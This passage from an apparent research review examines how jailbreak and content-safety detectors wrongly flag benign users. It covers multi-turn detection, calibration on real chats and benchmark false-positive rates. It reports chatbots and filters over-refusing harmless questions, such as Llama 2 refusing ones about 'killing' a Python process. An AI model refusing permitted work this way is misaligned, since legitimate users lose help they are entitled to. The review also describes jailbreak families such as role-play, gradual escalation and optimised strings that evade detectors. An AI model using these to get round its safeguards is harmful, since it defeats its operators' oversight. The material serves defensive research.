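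Suppose a medical student asks how nerve agents stop a person breathing and how the antidote works. In this example, with invented numbers, the topic leads the probe to give a logit of +3, or a 95% probability, which is high enough to trigger the classifier. The classifier processes both the question and the answer, which form an ordinary pharmacology lesson, and gives −5, or under 1%. The final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−5) = −0.6, or about 35%. If the system blocks only scores above 0, the student gets the answer.

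A low classifier score doesn't always cancel out a high probe score, however. If the classifier had given −3, which still means only a 5% chance of harm, the final score would have been +0.3 and the system would have blocked the answer. When the probe mistakenly gives +3, the classifier score has to be below about −3.7 for the student to get an answer, and a higher probe score would require an even lower classifier score.

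The probe can be very sensitive because a flag from it has no effect on the user except perhaps a slight delay. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier for a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had blocked everything it flagged, it would have refused 110 times as many exchanges. The classifier can't catch an attack that the probe misses, because it never examines exchanges the probe doesn't flag. It therefore makes sense to give the probe a low threshold and rely mainly on the combined score to avoid false refusals.

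Kramár and colleagues describe Google's cascade, in which a probe first scores each prompt. Low-scoring prompts pass, the highest-scoring ones are flagged immediately, and a language model makes the final decision on those in between. This saves money and performed well in their tests, but a benign prompt that gets a very high score is flagged without a second check.

A second detector also helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which suggests that a probe and a classifier share fewer mistakes. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so it may not hold for harmless questions from chemistry students.

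In at least one published case, adding a second stage increased false positives. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) used one small security model both as a fast classifier and as a judge that writes out its verdict. On a public set of jailbreak and benign prompts, the classifier had a false positive rate of 6.7% and the judge had a rate of 14.3%. Sending only the classifier's uncertain cases to the judge raised detection from 88.9% to 94.4%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 6.7% to 14.8%.

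## How is a sustained attempt told apart from an ordinary long conversation?

A user can spread a jailbreak attempt over many turns so that no single message looks harmful. Detecting such an attempt requires examining how the conversation develops, but ordinary conversations develop in many of the same ways, as people change the subject, ask for more detail, and repeat questions that the chatbot misunderstood.

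### What people try over several turns

In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to try to get a small Italian language model to break its rules. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, with about three messages each, and 185 of the attempts worked. Real attempts can therefore be much shorter than the 20-turn attacks that researchers often simulate.

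The study sorts the techniques into seven families: role-play and fiction, claims of special privileges, persuasion, overloading the model with complicated tasks, disguised wording, conflicting goals, and planting misleading material in the conversation. Persuasion includes repeating a request until the model complies, and planting misleading material includes gradual escalation, which starts with innocent questions. Just over half of the dialogues used role-play and fiction, a family that also covers harmless-sounding settings such as academic research. Students used this kind of framing by itself more often than any other technique, and it was the only one to succeed at least once on all nine tasks, but a real researcher would start a conversation in much the same way.

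Giarrusso and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak attempts and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% of them, and 78.0% when its instructions included the list of techniques. They tested no benign dialogues, so the list may also have increased false positives, especially among people who mention their research. The researchers consider unnecessary blocking the less severe error, which is reasonable for a single refused answer but not for a ban.

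### Drift and rephrasing

One common signal is drift, or how far a conversation has moved from where it began. To measure it, a detector uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that serve as coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) measures the distance between the user's opening request and a summary of the conversation so far. A student who starts by asking how vaccines work and ends by asking how viruses enter cells may drift as far as an attacker. A drift detector also misses attackers who set up a fictional character and stay on topic.

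Another signal is rephrasing after a refusal. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls near-duplicates of refused requests a strong indicator of a jailbreak attempt. But users also often reword harmless questions that were refused. One false positive can therefore prompt the rewording that triggers a second, which then looks like confirmation of the first.

Mishra and colleagues also track whether the chatbot refuses less often over a conversation, because a decline may mean that an attacker's repeated attempts are working. An innocent user who clarifies an ambiguous question produces the same pattern, since the chatbot refuses at first and then answers once the request is clear.

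### Running totals

A detector can combine several weak signals in a running total, so that many slightly suspicious messages count as much as one very suspicious message. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes such a system for government chatbots. After each message, the risk score r changes as follows, staying between 0 and 1:

new r = old r + 0.4 × δ × α + 0.15 × M + 0.2 × e + 0.03 × m

Here δ is the drift in topic, α is the message's similarity to a set of hostile texts, and e measures escalation. M is 1 if the message looks manipulative and 0 if it doesn't, and m is the number of manipulative messages so far. A clearly harmless message lowers the score by 0.03. The system monitors the conversation more closely when the score is above 0.5.

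Suppose a caseworker asks how people cheat the benefits system, and each question has a drift of 0.6, a similarity of 0.3 and an escalation of 0.2. Each question adds 0.072 + 0.04 = 0.112 to the score, which reaches 0.56 after five questions. The caseworker would need almost four clearly harmless messages to cancel out each question. If the system wrongly labels a message manipulative, that adds at least 0.15, which takes five harmless messages to undo.

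Patil simulated four of CivicShield's seven layers on 1,436 test cases, half of them attacks. Some were Patil's own and others came from independent benchmarks:

| Harmful requests | Patil's own | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| In the style of HarmBench | 76.7% caught (of 30) | 71.2% caught (of 416) |
| In the style of JailbreakBench | 70.0% caught (of 20) | 47.0% caught (of 100) |

With only 30 cases, the first gap could be due to chance, but the second is hard to explain that way. Patil concludes that tests written by a system's own designer overestimate its detection rate. Patil also wrote all the attacks that were spread over several turns. The system caught every gradual escalation and every slow change of topic, but there was no independent set to check this result against.

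CivicShield initially flagged 13.8% of the 720 benign cases. Patil then required some corroboration, such as a second flagged turn or a high risk score, before a flag from the filter that judges meaning could lead to a block. This reduced the overall false-positive rate to 2.9%, the figure in the paper's summary.

But 570 of the 720 benign cases were single questions, which could never produce a second flagged turn, and the system blocked none of them. The other 150 were conversations of three to ten turns, and the new rule left their FPR unchanged at 14.0%. That is 21 conversations, or 2.9% of all 720 cases, so every remaining false positive came from the long conversations the system was designed to judge. Patil had put security-related questions into 40% of these conversations to make the test harder.

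The running total flagged only one of the 150 benign conversations. Most of the false positives came from a separate anomaly detector, which flagged 16. It takes six measurements, including the number of turns, and flags a conversation if any of them is more than two standard deviations above the benign average. If a measurement has a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary conversations would exceed that limit. With six such measurements, all independent, about 13% would exceed at least one limit, which is close to the 10.7% that Patil found. The detector was therefore bound to flag many innocent users, some of them perhaps only because their conversations were long.

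### The shape of a conversation, and its length

Instead of measuring only how far a conversation has moved, a detector can look at the whole path it took. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, treat each message as a point in embedding space and join the points in order. Three of their measurements are easy to describe:

- Path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive messages.
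- Displacement is the straight-line distance from the first message to the last.
- Directness is displacement divided by path length. It is near 1 if the conversation heads steadily in one direction and near 0 if it wanders or returns to its starting point.

A conversation that moves steadily in one direction might come from an attacker escalating step by step, or from a student working through a textbook chapter. A conversation that keeps returning to an earlier point could come from an attacker retrying a refused request, or from a programmer whose fix still doesn't work.

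Ozmen and Majumdar had a language model attack four models, including a copy of itself, by gradually escalating its requests in 7,525 simulated conversations. They trained classifiers to predict which attacks had succeeded, based on the path each conversation took. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.991, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This near-perfect result came almost entirely from the length of the conversations. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack continued to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the classifiers' data made no difference, because each extra message also lengthens the path. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut them all to the first six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

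At that level, only about 30% of the attacks the classifiers picked out as successful had succeeded, compared with about 22% of all the remaining attacks. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that the classifiers wrongly picked out 40% to 46% of the failed attacks. Every conversation in the study was an attack, so these errors are not false positives on innocent users. The study provides no evidence on whether separating attackers from ordinary users would be easier or harder. Some information is available early, since the AUROC was still 0.61 after only two turns.

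Relying on conversation length can also cause false positives. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, an older test collection, every attack had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one. A detector could get a perfect score on CoSafe by counting messages, but it would then flag nearly everyone who asks a follow-up question.

Reading the words along with the structure reduces these mistakes. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) summarises each turn separately, then compares the summaries while looking back at individual words. The test included 8,182 safe conversations, some of them written to resemble attacks in length, changes of topic or growing complexity. The full detector flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations and caught 92.1% of jailbreaks. A version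 that compared the summaries without looking back at the words flagged 5.1% of the safe conversations and tended to wrongly flag instructional ones, which also build up step by step.

Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, flagged 5.8% of the safe conversations and caught 78.3% of the jailbreaks. The specialised detector had an advantage, though, because most of the safe test conversations came from the same public collections as its training data. Its false positive rate was 2.8%, but only about 3% of its flags would be correct on a service where 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack.

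### Why real conversations are harder than synthetic ones

Many researchers test their detectors on harmless conversations written by a language model, which tend to be tidy and stay on topic. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) show in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* that such tests can be misleading. They adapted GradSafe, a gradient-based detector, to score every group of three consecutive user messages and judge the conversation by its highest score. With a threshold chosen on synthetic data, it flagged 8.7% of 183 synthetic conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat.

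Some of those WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, so not every flag was a mistake, but the templates could hardly explain a rate of 90.9%. Length probably contributed, because most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns, while Sheta and colleagues chose real ones as long as the attacks.

They also found that automated attacks using gradual escalation scored no higher than ordinary WildChat conversations, and often lower. A threshold low enough to catch most of these attacks would also flag most innocent users. But this detector read only the user's messages, and in a gradual attack the harmful content often appears only in the chatbot's replies.

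Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, found a similar gap with a language model as the judge. GPT-4.1 halted none of the synthetic harmless conversations but about 13% to 14% of the harmless ones from WildChat.

Conf-Guard updates a score after every turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. It is mathematically guaranteed to stop a chosen share of attacks, say 90%, before the user receives a harmful reply, provided that new attacks resemble the ones used for calibration. Calibration usually limits false positives, but here it limits missed attacks, so the guarantee doesn't cap how many benign conversations are ended. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

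With thresholds set to halt 5% of harmless conversations, the best versions of Conf-Guard let through 3% to 13% of synthetic attacks. They let through 20% to 47% when people wrote the attacks and the harmless conversations came from WildChat.

Calibrating a detector on ordinary conversations greatly reduces false positives. Mishra and colleagues trained two versions of a detector on synthetic conversations and set the thresholds to catch 90% of the synthetic attacks. The two versions then flagged 80% and 100% of ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection. When the thresholds were instead set to flag at most 5% of the ShareGPT conversations, one version still caught 64% of the attacks and the other caught all of them. The perfect score may not carry over to real attacks, since these were synthetic.

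It's less clear whether a detector should read the whole history. Sheta and colleagues found that scoring each message separately worked better than scoring the entire conversation with a Llama model, but slightly worse with a Qwen model. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), adding the earlier user messages reduced the false positive rate from 51.2% to 22.0%. These percentages are consistent with a test on only 82 harmless conversations, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

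### How errors add up

That last test flagged a conversation if any turn in it scored too high, which is a common rule. Under this rule, a long conversation gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. If each exchange has a probability p of a false flag and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n exchanges is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A detector that wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 harmless exchanges (p = 0.05%) would wrongly flag 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or 9.5%, of users who have 200 harmless exchanges (n = 200).

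An obvious remedy is to act only after several flags. Suppose a company acts against an account after three flags in 100 messages. The chance of reaching three depends heavily on the user's own false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate per message | At least one flag in 100 messages | At least three flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 63% | 8% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 88% |

The rule works well for users with the 0.05% rate, because only about 1 in 50,000 of them would reach three flags. But someone whose work constantly involves alarming subjects might have a 5% rate, and would then have an 88% chance of reaching three flags despite doing nothing wrong.

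An average false positive rate (FPR) doesn't show whether false flags are spread evenly across users or concentrated on a few. Suppose two services each have a million innocent users who send 100 messages each, and both have an average FPR of 0.05% per message. On the first, every user has the same FPR, so about 49,000 people get at least one false flag, but only about 20 get three or more. On the second, 1% of users have an FPR of 5% and the rest are never falsely flagged, so only about 9,900 people get at least one false flag, but about 8,800 of them get three or more.

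The two services would publish the same error rate, but the second would wrongly act against about 450 times as many people. Requiring repeated flags filters out random errors but not systematic ones, which recur because the same person keeps asking about the same subjects. Real services probably fall between these two cases.

### An account's history

Some attackers split a task across separate conversations so that no single conversation contains enough evidence. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose tracking what each account has obtained over time. Experts first list the components that a type of misuse requires. After each session, the system records which of these the chatbot supplied, and it flags the account once it has obtained a chosen fraction of the list.

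Asking for the same component again doesn't add another tick, so five flags for the same innocent reason count as one piece of evidence. But ticks never expire, and the system ignores the user's stated purpose because attackers can lie about it. A web developer may need a login page one month and code for sending e-mail the next, and both could also be parts of a phishing scheme.

The risk to such a user grows with the age of the account. Suppose, for illustration, that a list has five components, the developer has a 10% chance of innocently needing each one in any given month, and the system flags accounts with three. The chance of a false flag would be about 13% after three months and 86% after a year. A system that never discards old entries will eventually flag some innocent long-term users unless the components are rare in ordinary work.

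### Stricter filters for repeat violators

A detector can also treat new messages differently depending on the account's history. Anthropic, for example, may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to repeat violators. This is sensible if the earlier violations were real, because a flag on someone with a record of misuse is more likely to be correct. But if the earlier flags were false positives with a common cause, the company would be applying a stricter filter to the users it already misjudges most.

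Anthropic may remove the stricter filter after a period of "no or few violations" but gives no numbers. Suppose the filter doubles a user's false-positive rate and Anthropic removes it after 100 messages with no more than two flags. A user whose rate rises from 0.05% to 0.1% is almost certain to return to the normal filter. A user whose rate rises from 5% to 10% has about a 0.2% chance of returning, but would have had a 12% chance of meeting the same condition under the normal filter. The stricter filter therefore makes it much harder for this user to return to the normal one.

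This problem arises only if the company counts flags as violations. If someone checked the flagged messages first and counted only real violations, an innocent user wouldn't get the stricter filter, however many of their messages were flagged.

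## How often do detectors flag benign messages in published tests?

The false-positive rate (FPR) in a published test depends heavily on which harmless messages the testers chose, so it is of little use without a description of the test set. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested their own guard model on several sets of harmless text and measured FPRs from 1.6% to 56.3%.

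### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Ordinary prompts rarely trigger false alarms, so testers who sample everyday chats must check a great many to find a few mistakes. Some researchers instead write harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such questions, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as asking how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, a historical atrocity or a fictional character's password. The set also includes 200 harmful questions that differ as little as possible from the harmless ones, to reveal models that answer everything.

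XSTest was originally designed to test whether chatbots refuse too often. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in a safe setting, such as a game or a film. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that a model has learned to react to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

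Developers of guard models now use XSTest too. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports an FPR of 4.8% for its guard, Arbiter, which would be 12 of the 250 questions. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't establish a general strength, although failures do reveal specific weaknesses. They also acknowledge that some of the question types are contrived.

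Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the work to build a much larger set, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one into five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other language models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless, and about 80,000 prompts passed. From these, the researchers picked about 1,000 especially difficult prompts that several leading models had refused.

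FPRs on the difficult subset are high partly because of this selection, which may also concentrate labelling mistakes. When Cui and colleagues checked the voting models against expert labels, the vote let through 16% of harmful prompts. They estimate that at most about 1.8% of the finished collection is harmful, or up to about 1,440 prompts, which is more than the whole difficult subset. Models refuse harmful prompts more readily than harmless ones, so the subset may contain an unusually large share of the harmful prompts, and detectors would be correct to flag those.

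Several recent tests compare the same detector on difficult and ordinary prompts. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes several versions of a probe. They flagged an average of 6.1% to 15.4% of the harmless prompts in two difficult sets, XSTest and OR-Bench, compared with 3.7% to 5.1% of ordinary prompts from WildChat and Alpaca, a collection of instructions. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found a smaller gap for the guard model Llama Guard, which flagged 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and 1.4% of 805 ordinary instructions.

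The gap between ordinary and difficult harmless prompts is far larger in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026). The paper scores each guard by subtracting the share of harmless prompts it blocks from the share of harmful prompts it blocks. One guard scored 87 points with ordinary harmless prompts and 22 with difficult ones. If the harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, its FPR was 65 points higher on the difficult set. For another guard the difference was only 9 points, so there is no standard factor for converting a difficult-set FPR into an everyday one.

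Difficult prompts are more useful than everyday chats for finding out why a detector flags benign messages. If a detector flags the question about the Python process but not the same question with "stop" in place of "kill", the word "kill" is clearly the problem. A 4% false positive rate on everyday chats doesn't show what caused the errors.

### Six filters on matched pairs

In December 2025, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, compared six filters on 417 harmful requests from public collections, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. These are the results before anyone disguised the harmful requests as jailbreaks:

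| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 (a general model from OpenAI) | 99% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |

Prompt Guard caught every harmful request because it flagged everything. The study's main conclusion is that at least one filter can detect nearly every published jailbreak technique, but the filter with the highest detection rate was often Prompt Guard. The results for o3 support the conclusion better, because o3 usually caught more than 90% of the jailbreak prompts and let most harmless requests through.

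The 100% is also hard to reconcile with the 0.6% FPR that Mariaccia and colleagues measured for Prompt Guard on their own plain benign prompts. Prompt Guard classifies text as benign, injection or jailbreak. One team may have counted the injection label as a flag while the other didn't, which could explain most of the difference.

The filters most often flagged harmless requests about physical harm, followed by those about privacy and sexual content. For example, they flagged requests for a poem about the Holocaust and for a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed in recent decades. Xin and colleagues conclude that even filters based on large models react to words such as "bomb" in historical or medical contexts.

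Some of the "harmless" labels are debatable. One request counted as wrongly flagged was for a social media thread on the most common methods of suicide, and another was for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely. Many services would want to refuse both, and under those services' rules the filters' false positive rates would be somewhat lower.

Xin and colleagues argue that once a filter catches nearly all attacks, developers should concentrate on reducing false positives. By their own figures, switching from Llama Guard to o3 would catch about 12 more of the 417 harmful requests but wrongly flag about 33 more of the 417 harmless ones. On a real service, where harmful requests are much rarer, there would be far more additional false positives for each additional harmful request caught.

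The argument depends on detection rates staying high. Xin and colleagues used published attacks, most of them designed to fool a chatbot rather than a filter. Attackers who know about the filter may be harder to catch, in which case developers who had stopped working on detection would have to resume.

### How much does the wording matter?

A jailbreak detector is in effect a statistical test of the hypothesis that a message is harmless. Statisticians call a false positive a Type I error, and they usually design tests to keep the Type I error rate within a chosen limit. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (ICML 2026), Punjabi pointed out that the detectors companies use don't guarantee such a limit, and proposed a permutation test that does.

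The test compares a prompt with other ways of saying the same thing. With 19 paraphrases, a number chosen here for easy arithmetic, it would work like this:

1. Write 19 paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Give all 20 versions to the detector and record their scores.
3. Count how many of the 20 score at least as high as the original, including the original itself, and divide by 20. The result is the p-value. If the original has the highest score, it is 1/20, or 0.05.
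4. Flag the original only if the p-value is at or below the chosen limit, say 0.05.

If the original is harmless and nothing about its wording is special, each of the 20 versions is equally likely to score highest. The original therefore scores highest one time in 20, so the FPR is 5%, or lower if some scores are tied. This holds for any detector, however its scores are distributed. It doesn't require a large sample, so statisticians call it a finite-sample guarantee.

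The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 20 versions would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails if paraphrases differ from originals in some regular way. For example, someone paraphrasing the question about killing a Python process might well write "stop" instead of "kill". The original would then be the only version with an alarming word and would rank first much more often than one time in 20.

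Punjabi audited five classifiers that do roughly the same job (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) on 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and the difficult part of OR-Bench. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases of these prompts. Rates in everyday use would be lower, since the original prompts came from sets that sound harmful.

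If the prompts were exchangeable, the p-values from any detector should also have been evenly spread, apart from ties, but they weren't. The largest gap between the actual and expected distributions was between 0.13 and 0.28, where 0 is a perfect match. This casts doubt on the assumption of exchangeability itself. The assumption is likely to fail for difficult OR-Bench prompts, because Cui and colleagues chose them for the refusals their exact wording had provoked.

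Punjabi then used the paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. False positive rates fell to 11–23%, in the best case to less than a seventh of the original rate. Detection on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers detected only 10–14% of the harmful requests, so they flagged them about as often as harmless ones.

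A probable reason the test misses harmful requests is that their paraphrases are harmful too. If all 20 versions score high, the original doesn't stand out and isn't flagged. Comparing a prompt with its own paraphrases controls false alarms by discarding much of the detector's information about harm, so most operators would do better to compare it with other people's harmless prompts.

### Why thresholds fail on real users' prompts

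Ordinary calibration makes that comparison, but it fails if the sample doesn't resemble real traffic. To measure how badly it fails, Tehabsim and colleagues paired five detectors with four small open chat models, giving 20 combinations, and collected twelve families of published jailbreaks.

Four of the detectors use signals from inside the chat model. GradSafe uses gradients, HiddenDetect looks for activations linked to refusal, and a simple probe learns from 1,600 labelled examples. The fourth, MTK, uses the same 1,600 examples as landmarks, half of them harmless and half harmful. At each layer of the model, it ranks the examples by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then computes

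r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ mⱼ

Here k is the number of nearby harmless examples MTK uses, and mⱼ is the number of harmful examples closer to the prompt than the j-th harmless one. The result, r, is the average rank of those k harmless examples. If k is 3 and the harmless examples rank 1st, 2nd and 3rd, r is 2. If they rank 1st, 3rd and 7th, with harmful ones in between, r is about 3.7. MTK tracks r across layers and flags prompts whose sequence of r values looks unusual for a harmless prompt.

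The fifth detector, a perplexity filter that scores short stretches of text, served as a baseline.

Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR stayed close to 5%. On 500 harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded 5%. The exception, HiddenDetect on the Mistral model, flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks.

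The thresholds failed because real prompts tend to score higher than curated ones. Suppose the scores in both groups form bell curves of the same width, but real prompts score one standard deviation higher on average. A threshold that flags 5% of curated prompts would then flag 26% of real ones, and a threshold that flags 1% of curated prompts would flag 9% of real ones.

Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 harmless examples that MTK and the probe learned from, so the Dolly prompts used to calibrate them were probably easier to recognize as harmless than unfamiliar prompts would be. But GradSafe and the perplexity filter also missed the target on every chat model, so familiarity with Dolly can't be the whole explanation.

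Tehabsim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Luck. With only 200 prompts, chance could push a 5% target up to about 9%, but most combinations were above even that.
- Sample size. When MTK's threshold came from an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, its FPR was lower than with Dolly.
- Hidden attacks. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

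Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat likewise worked better on ToxicChat, though neither match was exact. A company without its own chat logs would therefore do better to set thresholds on real conversations from another service than on tidy instructions like Dolly's.

### What recalibration costs

Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the FPRs back to around 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. These are the results for Llama 2, with detection averaged over the twelve families:

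| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught | FPR on ToxicChat, threshold from ToxicChat | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

MTK reached its 96.5% detection rate at a threshold that also flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

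The averages also hide large differences between types of attack. On Llama 3, the recalibrated MTK caught 95.6% of one family of attacks but 0.2% of another, in which a computer-optimised string accompanies the request. The string apparently caused the misses, since on a broader set of 850 requests of this type, MTK caught 0.7% with the string and 96.9% without it. The perplexity filter did badly overall, but it caught every attack in the second family on three of the four chat models, because such strings are so unlike normal text. Perplexity filters may therefore still be worth running alongside better detectors.

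MTK's AUROC was 0.918 for the family it almost entirely missed. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks when its threshold is set for a low FPR. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the rest. The AUROC is then 0.94, but an FPR of 5% requires a threshold above 95% of harmless prompts, so the detector catches none of the attacks.

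Similarly, on Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the same family at an FPR of 5.4% and would have caught all of it at an FPR of 7.6%. Gaps like these appeared in 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and chat model, where at least one family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%.

At a stricter target false positive rate of 1%, the best internal detector, the probe on Llama 3, caught 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest average AUROC, 0.962 on the same model, but caught only 17.4%. Even 1% is lenient for a system that blocks replies automatically, given that Anthropic's complete system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in its live trial.

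Giving a detector examples of an attack it misses can make it worse at detecting other attacks when the false positive rate is held fixed. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful examples with ones resembling a family of attacks it had missed, then recalibrated it. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%, a loss most operators would accept. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

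### How far these results apply

All four chat models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so they are far smaller and older than the models behind today's leading chatbots. Larger models may separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly. The probe was also trained on only 1,600 examples, whereas Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on more than a million labelled passages. Other detectors that use a model's internals may therefore do better than 41.6%, the best result in this group.

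The results also look too good for two other reasons. None of the attacks were adapted to the detectors, as a determined attacker's would be. MTK's released settings ranked first or second by average AUROC among about 50 random alternatives on every chat model, so its typical performance may be worse. The figures at a target FPR of 1% are also rather imprecise, because that rate amounts to five false alarms in 500 harmless prompts.

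Tehabsim and colleagues adapted HiddenDetect and had to transfer GradSafe to three of the four models, so these two detectors were not quite the originals. The detection rates also include attack prompts that would not have produced anything dangerous. When the researchers examined 40 replies that an automatic judge had labeled harmful, only 3 met their stricter standard of usable harm.

The finding about false positives is better supported than the detection rates, because it appeared with nearly every detector and on two collections of real chats. GradSafe's FPR was 0.2% on OR-Bench prompts in *HE-Guardrail*, 12% on the harmless requests in Xin and colleagues' pairs, and 30.4% on ToxicChat prompts with the Dolly threshold on Mistral. The prompts, chat models and thresholds all differed, so a buyer who had read only one of these papers would be badly misinformed about how much GradSafe's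 FPR varies.

Oblakov and colleagues set one test collection aside until their guard model was final. The model wrongly flagged 4.3% and 19.3% of harmless replies in the tests they had used during development, but 40 of 71 (56.3%) in the reserved collection. These replies continued role-play from jailbreak attempts, and the model received each one without the prompt. The chatbot had refused in 40 of the 71 replies, and the model still flagged 22 of those refusals. The sample is small, but the uncertainty interval for the 56.3% rate, 45% to 67%, is well above both earlier rates.

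The same guard flagged 1.6% of normally typed harmless requests in Russian and 26.2% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Training on disguised text was meant to help it understand such requests. Later rounds of that training repeatedly improved either the detection of disguised attacks or the false-alarm rate on disguised harmless text while worsening the other.

Comparisons of many detectors often find high false positive rates (FPRs). Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 openly released guard models on the same benchmarks, some of which contain deliberately difficult harmless prompts, and found a median FPR of 22.7%. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma series wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

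### When toxicity classifiers met chatbot prompts

Chatbot detectors had trouble with mismatched data before anyone tried to calibrate MTK. In 2023, most research on toxicity detection still relied on social media posts. Lin and colleagues tested whether the available classifiers would work on chatbot prompts by running four of them on *ToxicChat*, a dataset in which 7.1% of prompts are toxic.

| Classifier | Precision | Toxic prompts caught |
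|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% |

Perspective and OpenAI's classifier missed nearly all the toxic prompts, but their figures imply a false positive rate well below 1%. HateBERT had the opposite problem and must have flagged most of the harmless prompts. Its precision was lower than the share of toxic prompts in the collection, so picking prompts at random would have given slightly higher precision.

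Lin and colleagues attribute these failures to differences in how people write. Social media users mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can look like a polite one. To test this, they trained the same small language model on different datasets. After training on half of ToxicChat, it caught 68.7% of the toxic prompts in the other half, with a precision of 75.9%. The best of the older datasets was ConvAbuse, which contains abuse directed at earlier chatbots. After training on that, the model caught 46.7%, with a precision of 59.5%. Some of the older datasets were ten times as large as ToxicChat, so the source of the training data mattered more than the amount.

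Later tests on ToxicChat mostly report an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

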